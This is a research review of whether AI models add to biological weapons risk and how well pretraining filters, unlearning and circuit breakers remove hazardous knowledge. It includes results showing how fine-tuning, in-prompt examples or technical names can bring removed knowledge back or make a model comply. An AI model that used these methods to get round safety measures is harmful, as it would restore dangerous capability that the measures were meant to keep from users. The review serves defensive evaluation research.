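*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, the paper defines tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. Once somebody puts it into words, it is no longer tacit. The paper breaks the supposed barrier into separate abilities, such as obtaining materials or carrying out a procedure, and argues that a model can give verbal guidance on each.

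Brent and McKelvey concluded that AI models could already guide motivated people towards biological weapons, and they offer two kinds of evidence. The first is a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself from the internet to make explosives, which they consider harder than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses. The second is a set of conversations with three models from 2024, in which they judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a dangerous virus from synthetic genetic material.

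The terrorist's case proves that lack of training doesn't always stop someone, but gives little indication of how often it does. His notes describe repeated troubleshooting, so he seems to have learned some of his skill through practice. The conversations test whether a model can produce correct instructions when knowledgeable people ask the questions, but not whether a beginner would ask the same questions or could carry out the answers.

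The trial by Hong and colleagues came closer to testing that, though with an easier virus and separate tasks. If clear instructions were nearly sufficient, and the models of 2024 could already give them, access to the stronger models of 2025 should have made a large difference, but the difference was small or uncertain on every task. Still, the trial supports part of the argument, because many novices learned to grow cells without a teacher, and some of the worst difficulties came from wrong explicit advice. The trial did not show how much better novices would have done if all the advice had been right.

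Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The critical length of wire in Collins's laser, for example, can be stated in one sentence, so Brent and McKelvey could say that it was never a lasting barrier. Yet a model trained on the articles of the time would not have learned it. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still lists limited tacit knowledge and bench skill as significant barriers for non-experts. It adds that scientists from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These scientists already have much of the manual skill, so explicit knowledge could help them more than it would help a novice. No published laboratory trial seems to have tested this.

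### No physical trial with current models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial in a physical laboratory with models released in 2026. The newest model in Active Site's trial came out in August 2025, a few days before the trial ended. METR recommends a new trial about every six months, but Active Site's cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

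Forecasts are a poor substitute for trials. Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report median predictions of 12% success without models and 27% with them. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% without models and 40% with them. After learning the results, the group expected a repeat in 2026 to find a success rate of only 7% with models, which may be an overcorrection.

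*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic tasks, on a computer. It gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test has only 20 tasks, and its criteria are based on what the scientists decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

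### Letting robots do the handling

In an automated laboratory, machines do the handling, so a novice doesn't need to be taught manual skill. In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 small experiments to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply, and Ginkgo's robots carried them out. After six rounds, the cost had fallen to $422 a gram, compared with a previous record of $698, according to Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*.

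GPT-5 used the results of each round to choose what to try next, so it did not have to derive the best recipe from theory. People chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came when they gave the model internet access and analysis tools and also switched to better biological materials, so it is unclear how much of it was due to the model. The goal was also unusually easy to measure. A robot can test thousands of mixtures for yield, but somebody has to know what to measure and build an automated test for it.

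Few outsiders have such robots, but they can increasingly hire them. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a service Ginkgo opened in March 2026 that accepts a protocol in ordinary language and quotes a price for running it. Like other suppliers, Ginkgo can refuse an order. If a dangerous order got through, the customer's lack of laboratory skill would no longer prevent harm, and success would depend much more on whether the customer or the model could specify the right protocol.

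## Models trained on filtered data

Some of the help that AI models gave novices in these trials was explicit knowledge, which a pretraining filter might have removed. To measure what a filter removes, researchers can train two models in the same way, one on the full text and one on the filtered text, and give both the same tests. Training models from scratch is expensive, so few teams have published such comparisons. Most of the models they compared were far smaller than commercial models, and the tests covered harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge.

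### What the Deep Ignorance models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions.

A "strong" filter skipped the classifier in the two-stage pipeline and deleted every document with two or more of the listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the web phase and 9.36% from the final phase. A "weak" filter did the same in the web phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%.

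The table gives the models' scores on two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions and on general tests. Random guessing would score 25% in each of the first three rows.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
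| Average of MMLU and three tests of language and common sense | 56.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost a large part of the proxy knowledge and very little else. The higher average of the model trained with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. This increase looks more like variation between training runs than a benefit of filtering.

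The filter was crude and removed a great deal of harmless text, but the models' general scores barely fell, at least on these tests. On a set of labelled documents that included ordinary web pages, the term search caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. In their plain-language account, O'Brien and colleagues lean towards thinking that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

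### Answering by elimination

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal part of the answer. Someone who has never baked can't say how long a loaf takes, but will probably choose forty minutes if the options are two minutes, forty minutes, ten hours and two days.

O'Brien and colleagues built the stricter tests because of this weakness. They showed three other models the options for each WMDP biology question without the question itself, and the models picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 (1,273 ÷ 64) if they had guessed blindly and independently. The stricter multiple-choice test leaves out those 405 questions. The filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on them, so the original test would have overstated their knowledge.

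In the other strict version, a program scores each answer separately. It calculates the probability the model assigns to the answer after the question, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. The team dropped questions with answers such as "all of the above", which left 1,076.

The two versions give different impressions of how much the filtered models know. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Its multiple-choice score is then

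> accuracy = k + (1 − k) ÷ 4

On this reading, the unfiltered model knew about 24% of the answers and the filtered ones knew 12% to 14%. But a model that knew no answers could score 33% by ruling out one wrong option per question and guessing among the other three. The filtered models may have mostly done this, since they scored close to chance when they could not compare the options.

Ruling out options can reflect an understanding of the general biology that the filter left in the data. But some of the score may have little to do with understanding. In another experiment, the team rewrote papers on sensitive biology to contain false information and added them to the last phase of training. They expected the filtered models to become more ignorant, but the proxy scores often rose. False papers can't teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the papers made the models more familiar with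 biological language and therefore better at guessing.

A score near chance on the second version doesn't prove that a model never learned the material either, because it may have learned a fact but assign a low probability to the test's wording of it. Llama 3.1 8B, a widely used open-weight model of similar size, gets 65% on the stricter multiple-choice test but only 46% when each answer is scored separately. Its scores also show how little O'Brien's unfiltered model had learned.

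### Anthropic's one-third cut

Chen and colleagues also used WMDP questions, and reported that their filter reduced performance by 33%. The model's accuracy fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The larger figure refers to the margin over the 25% that blind guessing would get:

> (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost one-third of its margin over chance. Stating the loss as a share of the margin is fair because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, but a margin that small also makes the percentage imprecise. Each accuracy has a stated error of 0.4 points either way, so at the extremes the cut could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. By the same calculation, O'Brien's filters cut the margin on the stricter multiple-choice test by 42% and 50%.

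The score doesn't show why two-thirds of the margin remained. The filter may have missed relevant documents, or the model may have narrowed down the answers with ordinary science. A stricter threshold might have removed more, but Chen and colleagues found that aggressive filtering mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, scores did not drop significantly in those subjects or on the other harmless tests.

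They also found that a good classifier does not always make a good filter. A large model given written rules was slightly better than a small trained classifier at telling harmful from harmless text in documents written by language models. But when they added the large model to the filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They attribute this to differences between real training documents and the model-written ones.

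### Training the knowledge back in

Filtering an open-weight model's training data is useful only if the model still lacks the filtered knowledge after further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the 24,453 papers on sensitive biology that accompany WMDP, including those the test questions were based on. Two passes through the papers took 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens, and 17 hours on two high-end chips. Every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored lower than the unfiltered model had before fine-tuning.

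The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts how a finished model processes hazardous text. After a small amount of fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models scored as high as the unfiltered model again. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the protection, but it did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that circuit breaking mostly hides knowledge, whereas the filtered models had never acquired it.

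Earlier studies of this kind of attack ran for at most 3,000 steps. But 300 million tokens is still less than 0.06% of each model's original training text, and someone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more for little extra money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore claim only that filtering resists tampering, and don't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good documents. The attack may also have been weaker than its length suggests, because each paper appeared only twice and models seldom learn a fact from so few exposures. An attacker who repeated or paraphrased the papers might do better.

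The filtered models could still use information they were given. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Two other teams removed toxic text from their training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues examined two of one team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much more likely to comply with a harmful request after seeing examples of compliance in the prompt.

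This fits O'Brien and colleagues' view that filtering works better for precise facts than for propensities. But the models were small, at 1.7 billion parameters, and the team warns against assuming that larger ones would behave the same way.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a model trained without any images that an automated labeller had marked as unsafe, yet 16.6% of its test outputs were unsafe. The figure rose to 25.3% after further training on only safe images. A generator can presumably combine elements of safe pictures into an unsafe one. If so, this is closer to derivation than to recall, and filtering should be similarly weak against any hazardous ability that combines ordinary abilities in a new way.

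### Whether larger models fill the gaps

Larger models are generally better at working things out, so they might fill the gaps that a filter leaves, which would make filtering less useful as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering out medicine, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They trained one series on unfiltered text, one with whole medical documents removed, and two with individual medical tokens filtered out.

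Rathi and Radford compared the models by their *loss* on medical articles, a measure of prediction error that is high when a model gives a low probability to the words that actually come next. They plotted the unfiltered models' loss against the computation used to train them, then used that curve to estimate how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model's medical loss. The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With medical documents removed, the figure was about 1/30.

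These ratios can be converted to model sizes by taking their square roots, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. On medical text, token filtering, with a ratio of 7,000, reduced a model of 1.8 billion parameters to the level of one about 84 times smaller, with about 22 million. Document filtering, with a ratio of 30, reduced it to the level of one about 5.5 times smaller, with about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the curve below that size and is probably rough.

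The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. If larger filtered models had been filling in the missing knowledge, they would have been catching up with the unfiltered ones, and the slowdown would have shrunk towards one. Larger filtered models predicted medical text better than smaller ones, but they improved more slowly than unfiltered models. Presumably the unfiltered models used their extra capacity to learn more medical detail, and the filtered ones had much less of it to learn.

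Question-answering tests support the same conclusion. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering. On common health questions that called for written answers, the model trained with medical tokens removed was correct at most a tenth as often as an unfiltered model. In one answer, a filtered model wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

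The model trained on data with medical tokens removed could still recognise medical questions as a category. After the same training to refuse medical questions, this model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Why small models do not settle the question

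These results are strong evidence that increasing a model's size does not by itself make up for missing knowledge, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters. They are much weaker evidence about capable models that reason at length before answering. A model with 1.8 billion parameters is poor at working through a hard problem even when it has the relevant knowledge, and in these exams it had to answer immediately. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few passages that slip past a filter or from a few examples in a prompt.

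The medical filter removed medical principles as well as details, because Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, along with symptoms and treatments. The experiment shows that models of this size can't reconstruct medicine from the rest of biology, but it doesn't show whether a model that kept the principles could reconstruct the details. That question is closer to what a developer would need to know about a filter that leaves textbooks in place.

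Medicine and biology also proved hard to separate completely. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion parameters. Small models' exam scores can stay near chance even while their predictions improve, so *DETER* measured the loss on the correct answers instead. In the largest models, filtering raised this loss about a third as much on biology questions as on medical ones, whether it removed documents or tokens.

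Loss is also an imperfect measure because it can recover before the knowledge does. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their largest document-filtered model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. This took about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, compared with about 230,000 for the token-filtered model. A novel's length of text can't contain all the medicine that the filter removed, so the model probably learned mainly how medical papers are written, which the unfiltered model had not been trained on in the same way.

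Studies appear to disagree about how much harder it is to undo document filtering than unlearning. Rathi and Radford, who measured next-word prediction, found that undoing filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. O'Brien and colleagues, who tested with exam questions, found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as such methods. The results may differ because style helps a model far more with predicting the next word of a paper than with answering a question about it.

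Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, largely avoided the difference in style by training a small model on Wikipedia with only the biology articles removed. The model had 254 million parameters, about a quarter as many as Glarou and Jaggi's largest, but needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. When the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, it needed 92 million. The training methods also differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that the 100,000-token figure greatly understates how many tokens it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

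### Catching what a filter misses

Shilov and colleagues focused mainly on harmful documents that a filter fails to recognise. In their method, text labelled as biology can change only a small reserved part of the network, which they set to zero after training. Unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved part more than the rest, so this step removes much of what the network learned from it too.

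In models trained on English and Spanish children's stories, with some of the Spanish left unlabelled, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

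Glarou and Jaggi instead used some of the deleted documents during training, adjusting the model at regular intervals to make its predictions of medical text worse. The fine-tuning needed to restore the largest model's medical loss rose from about 100,000 tokens to 2.1 million, but a few hundred medical papers would still supply that much text.

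## Rediscovery tests on models

The filtered models in these experiments were small and usually had to answer at once, so they had little chance to work out what a filter had removed. A rediscovery test gives a model that chance. Researchers withhold a known result, give the model a problem that the result would solve, let it reason, and check whether it finds the result. Grading is fairly easy because people already know the answer, but it is much harder to be sure that the model doesn't already know it.

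### Two proposals

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it can arrive at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) mentions this idea as the "Einstein test". If the model succeeded, and its training text contained nothing written later, recall could not explain the success. But the model would still not have derived general relativity from textbook physics alone, because text from 1911 already contains Einstein's special relativity of 1905 and astronomers' measurements of an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory does not explain.

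*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes making a trained model unlearn a single result, instead of training a new model. Researchers would also remove the result's "forget-closure" (its paraphrases, the intermediate steps of its proof, and the chains of reasoning that lead to it) so that the model can't piece the result together from them. After checking for remaining traces of this material, they would give the model some permitted axioms and tools and ask for the result. A proof checker or a set of hidden tests would mark the answer. Yang did not test the method.

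When a model reconstructs a deleted fact by another route, safety researchers count it as a failure of unlearning, but Yang would count it as a discovery. His definition has a gap, because a theorem follows from axioms, and deleting everything that entails the theorem would delete those too, leaving the model nothing to derive it from. If researchers delete less, the outcome depends on where they stop. A developer who filters training text must also choose how much general science to leave in.

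### Making models forget an algorithm

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned Yang's idea into an experiment. They chose 20 classic algorithms, which are standard procedures for tasks such as finding the shortest route through a network. Algorithms suit a rediscovery test because they follow from logic, and a computer can check a candidate in seconds. The team used two versions of Qwen3-4B, only one of which reasons at length before answering, and Gemma-4-12B, which also reasons. All three are open-weight models, with 4 billion parameters in each Qwen version and 12 billion in Gemma.

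To suppress an algorithm, the team first fine-tuned a model on about 3,000 questions about it, paired with answers that claimed not to know it. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote several answers to each of 40 to 60 questions, and a separate grading model rewarded only those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. About 20,000 ordinary mathematics and programming examples helped preserve the model's other skills. Repeating this process for every combination of model and algorithm produced 60 altered models. When later questioned about the suppressed algorithm, these models revealed nothing about it in 90% to 96% of answers, on average.

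Each altered model then received a programming problem with a time limit that, as far as the team could tell, only the missing algorithm or an equivalent could meet. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, a second copy of the same model diagnosed the error. The team ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and a step-by-step description in words.

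The team also read every program that passed, because a flawed program can pass tests. One task was to find the item that fills more than half of a long list without keeping a tally. Gemma submitted a program that checked 64 positions in a fixed, random-looking order. This almost always works, but someone who knew the order could construct a list that makes it fail, so the team rejected the program.

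### Which algorithms came back

Without hints, all three models failed to rediscover the same nine of the 20 algorithms. Gemma gives the clearest comparison because it had solved all 20 problems at least once before unlearning. The table shows its success rates on some of these problems.

| Algorithm | Task | Before unlearning | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
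| Dijkstra | Shortest routes from one place | 52% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | The same, when some steps have a negative cost | 94% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
| Prim | Cheapest network that joins every point | 86% | 3% | 0% | 94% |
| Majority vote | Item that fills more than half of a list | 95% | 0% | 3% | 88% |
| Strassen | Multiplying two grids of numbers | 61% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Hungarian | Cheapest assignment of workers to jobs | 82% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
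| Average of all 20 | | 80% | 35% | 41% | 73% |

Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly takes the nearest place whose distance is not yet final and checks whether going through it shortens any other route. Someone working through a small road map by hand could discover this, because each step suggests the next. Strassen's algorithm multiplies two grids of numbers. If you cut each grid into quarters, the obvious method needs eight smaller multiplications. Strassen found that adding and subtracting certain quarters first reduces this to seven. Anyone who knows school algebra can check his combinations, but nothing in the problem suggests which ones to try.

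The majority-vote algorithm shows that an answer can be short and still hard to find. The algorithm goes through a list with one candidate and a counter, adding one when the next item matches the candidate and subtracting one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate whenever the counter is at zero. No model found this without a hint. Given a step-by-step description, all three could program it, and one succeeded every time. The principle of the hydrogen bomb may also have been short but hard to find.

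Harder algorithms came back less often. Zhao and colleagues compared their results with the difficulty ratings on a competitive programming website. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with low ratings, with majority vote the only exception, and no model recovered any of the six with higher ratings. (The other two had no rating.)

The difficulty of the reasoning can't fully explain which algorithms the models recovered. Prim's algorithm is almost the same as Dijkstra's, except that it picks the next point by the length of a single link instead of the whole route, yet Gemma recovered Dijkstra's in 88% of attempts and Prim's in 3%. Dijkstra's was also the algorithm that unlearning removed least thoroughly. Gemma and the reasoning version of Qwen still revealed some of it in more than a quarter of their answers to test questions. Gemma also did better on the Dijkstra task after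 unlearning than before, perhaps because the original model often recalled a common version of the algorithm that is too slow for this task.

For Strassen's algorithm, only Gemma's result is informative. Neither Qwen model had solved the problem without a step-by-step hint even before unlearning.

Feedback raised the success rate but did not help the model rediscover any additional algorithms. Without a diagnosis of its errors, the reasoning version of Qwen succeeded in 20.5% of attempts. Its answers grew shorter from round to round, and it sometimes gave up or attributed its failures to the testing software. It reached 30.1% with a copy of itself as reviewer and 36.6% with a stronger model as reviewer, but it recovered only half of the algorithms in each case. Given 128 attempts, the model that reviewed itself found no new algorithms after the first round. Zhao and colleagues suggest that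 success depends mostly on an attempt's initial direction, so fresh attempts may help more than further revision.

### Leftover knowledge and damaged skill

Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, because unlearning leaves traces and a model may partly remember what it appears to rediscover. The results for Dijkstra's algorithm support this. A model that has unlearned one algorithm presumably also still knows closely related ones, and adapting one of those is much easier than starting from nothing. A pretraining filter that removed the whole subject would remove the related algorithms too.

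But unlearning can also lower rediscovery rates. After unlearning, Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 68%, and the version that had unlearned one text-processing algorithm scored 46%. The grading rules may have done more specific harm. They required the grading model to withhold the reward whenever an answer correctly stated the algorithm's core mechanism, even if the model had newly derived it. The training therefore discouraged the models from working out the algorithm as well as from remembering it. The team kept programming tasks out of this training to limit the damage, but the damage could still have carried over to them.

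Step-by-step hints help to separate these explanations. With hints, Gemma could program Strassen's algorithm and majority vote most of the time, so it had kept the necessary programming skill but had failed to come up with the idea on its own. It mostly failed to program the Hungarian algorithm even with hints. That algorithm may be easy to get wrong, or the training may have damaged something the model needed. Either way, Gemma's 0% on the Hungarian algorithm without hints is poor evidence about whether a model could derive the idea.

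### Blocking only the name

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept the models' weights unchanged but stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name. They collected the tokens that a model used to begin the name, including misspellings and the names of other algorithms, and set the probability of those tokens to zero. This experiment also included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters.

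Average success fell by 28% and 39% in the two smaller models and by 19% and 21% in the larger ones, relative to their starting rates. Gemma-4-12B's success rate on Strassen's algorithm fell from 61% to under 1%. The knowledge was all still in the models, so they must have been using the name to retrieve it.

The models also lost some general ability. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the blocked tokens in one model included single capital letters such as B, D and F, which a model also needs for other tasks. Across the four models, scores dropped by about four percentage points on general programming tests and six on mathematics tests. These drops are too small to account for the whole 23-point average fall in success, but they may explain part of it.

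A model can therefore seem to lack knowledge when it lacks only a cue. Tests of a filtered or unlearned model should include prompts that contain the technical names, since a knowledgeable user would supply them. The experiment also shows that these models could seldom derive the answer instead. If Gemma could have worked out Strassen's algorithm within its 20 rounds, losing the name would have made little difference.

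### Models trained on old text

A model trained only on old text has no later discoveries in its training data, so researchers don't need to remove knowledge of them. Luo and colleagues trained one such model, TypewriterLM, on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They compared it with several other models, including GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900, and Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on text from before 1931.

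| Model | Parameters | Easier school science questions | Events before the cutoff that it could date and describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43% | 6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 4 billion | 77% | Not tested |

On a harder set of science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28% and GPT-1900 scored 24%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. We can learn little from such a model's failure to produce general relativity, because it also fails at school science.

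These models are weak partly because little old text exists and nobody can write more. TypewriterLM's collection holds 54 billion tokens, about a tenth of what O'Brien and colleagues used for a model of similar size. The tests are also written in modern English, which puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen model's score fell from 66% to 54%.

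### How later knowledge gets in

Even text from a historical library contains leakage. Talkie could name the American president of 1936, although its training text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930. TypewriterLM produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to the library's catalogue, where the recorded date for a journal or other series can be the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s can therefore be listed as older than 1913 if the series began before then. Scanned books can also contain later library stamps and catalogue notes, and one earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google".

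Modern knowledge can also enter a model through the training that teaches it to answer questions. Developers normally use examples written by modern people or modern models, as Hla did for GPT-1900. Luo and colleagues instead built every example answer from the words of a passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model still wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples, though people checked these for later knowledge. Talkie's developers trained their model using a modern model's judgements, which can pass on modern habits of thought without any particular fact.

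A modern grader can also bias the results. Luo and colleagues had a Gemini model choose the historical events for their test and mark the answers, and they acknowledge that this favours events the modern model knows. The risk would be greater in an Einstein test, because a grader that knows general relativity might read it into a vague remark about gravity and space. The person who writes the prompt also knows which puzzle turned out to matter, so the prompt already supplies the right question. Dobson and Selden found that coming up with the right question is much of the work.

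Measured leakage was low under the strict standard, which required the right year and some correct detail. TypewriterLM met that standard for about 0.1% of events after 1913, but also for only about 6% of events before 1913, which its training was meant to cover. A model that reproduces so little of what it was trained on will also reproduce little of what has leaked. Larger historical models would be better candidates for an Einstein test, but they would also learn more from each misdated volume.

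### Taking the names away

An easier approach is to disguise the question instead of changing what the model knows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small test of this kind. A 20-billion-parameter open-weight model read about five scientific disputes, three historical and two invented for the test. It had to say which of two competing accounts reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would be right half the time. One dispute was between Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory of the aether, a substance once thought to carry light. With the real names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With every name replaced, it was right in 48% when the statistics were left in and 53% when they were removed.

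The model was probably drawing on memorised history rather than evaluating the theories. The relativity case supports this even though the model still got it right every time without the names, because the formula is famous enough to be recognisable whatever its symbols are called.

Recall explains the results on the two constructed disputes less well. The model could hardly have read about them before, yet it scored 83% with names and 25% without. Names must have helped in some way other than recalling history, perhaps because meaningful words make a problem easier to reason about. The test covered only five disputes and one model, so it shows little beyond the risk of mistaking a correct answer to a famous case for discovery.

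Researchers can also test models on results too recent for them to have read. In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) had AI agents work through the research questions behind 30 neuroscience papers and found that the agents did worse on papers published after their training ended. Cui concludes that some of the agents' apparent competence was memory, although the more recent papers might also be harder.

### Discoveries and facts seen once

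Uzunoglu and colleagues also test models on recent results, but they start from a theory about which training data make discovery possible. They build on Kalai and Vempala's proof about the monofact rate (the share of facts seen only once in training). The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model almost no chance of guessing a new fact correctly. Uzunoglu and colleagues drop this assumption for the *frontier*, a limited set of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle.

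Suppose that each frontier statement has a probability of being true between α and β, and that a share ρ of the model's unseen statements falls outside the frontier, where almost everything is false. If the model is well calibrated and the training set is large, then approximately

> α × (1 − ρ) × monofact rate ≤ share of output that is new and true ≤ β × monofact rate

If the monofact rate is 40%, frontier statements have a 10% to 30% chance of being true, and at least half of a model's new statements land on the frontier, then new truths make up between 2% (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4) and 12% (0.3 × 0.4) of its output. Most of its new statements are false. Even frontier statements with a one-in-five chance of being true include, on average, four falsehoods for every discovery, so somebody still has to test them.

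The team tested the theory by fine-tuning two models, with 12 billion and about 20 billion parameters, on data in which they controlled the monofact rate. In the materials task, a model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a partial description of the crystal structure, and had to give the exact formula. A monofact in this task was a combination of elements with only one example in the training set. The training data came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. In the genomics task, the model had to find the single change to a short stretch of DNA that produces a given pattern of gene activity.

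In both tasks, discoveries rose steadily with the monofact rate. More reasoning before the answer led to more discoveries, but training on more monofacts still helped. The trend also held when the team controlled for variety by fixing the training set at 10,000 examples of 5,000 element combinations and changing only how the examples were spread among them. The trend disappeared when the model went through the same examples three or five times. In those runs, the model's calibration got worse as the monofact rate rose, which fits the theory.

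The result most relevant to filtering is that models trained only on the genomics examples did far worse on materials, and their monofact rate no longer made any difference. Like Rathi and Radford's medical filtering, this suggests that examples from one subject are a poor substitute for examples from another. A filter that removes a few facts but leaves many closely related ones may leave the model in a good position to guess what was removed.

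However, the experiment varied only the last stage of training. Both models had already been trained on a great deal of chemistry and biology, so their real monofact rates are unknown. The "discoveries" were also narrow, because the question supplied the elements and much of the structure, leaving the model only to complete the formula. A formula missing from a database may also have already appeared in the scientific literature.

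### What carries over to filtering

The tests probably make rediscovery look easier than it would be for someone without the answer, because of how they pose the problems. Zhao and colleagues told the models how fast the missing algorithm had to be, which also revealed that such an algorithm exists. That gives away much of what is surprising about Strassen's algorithm, since most people would assume that eight multiplications are necessary. Dobson and Selden had the same kind of advantage because they knew that a bomb was possible.

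Strict marking has the opposite effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues accepted only the formula recorded in the database, even if another material would have had the desired properties. Gemma's rejected program for the majority problem would have satisfied most people who needed an answer. Someone who wants a practical result can use any method that works, so a model that fails to rediscover the known method may still find an adequate one.

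The main reason for caution is the small size of the models tested. The largest model that Zhao and colleagues put through unlearning has 12 billion parameters, and the models that managed better without names were the larger ones. Frontier models are far more capable, and some have produced new mathematical results that were not in their training text. The failures of small models on Strassen's algorithm therefore set no limit on what a frontier model could derive.

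None of these experiments quite reproduces what a developer would create by filtering. To do that, an experiment would have to train a capable model from scratch on text that keeps a subject's principles but omits its details, then give it plenty of time to reason about the gaps. Zhao and colleagues ruled out retraining because of its cost, and the historical models, which were trained from scratch, are too weak to work out much by reasoning.

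## Reasoning at inference time as a way around gaps in training data

Filtering removes statements from the training data, but a model that can reason can also infer what follows from the statements that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented family. A model that has forgotten that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child can work it out if it still knows that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father. In a real family this inference could be wrong, because Wyatt might be Camila's stepchild. How well a stronger model could fill a harder gap depends on how many chains of inference lead to the missing fact and how reliably the model can follow one.

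### Closing every route

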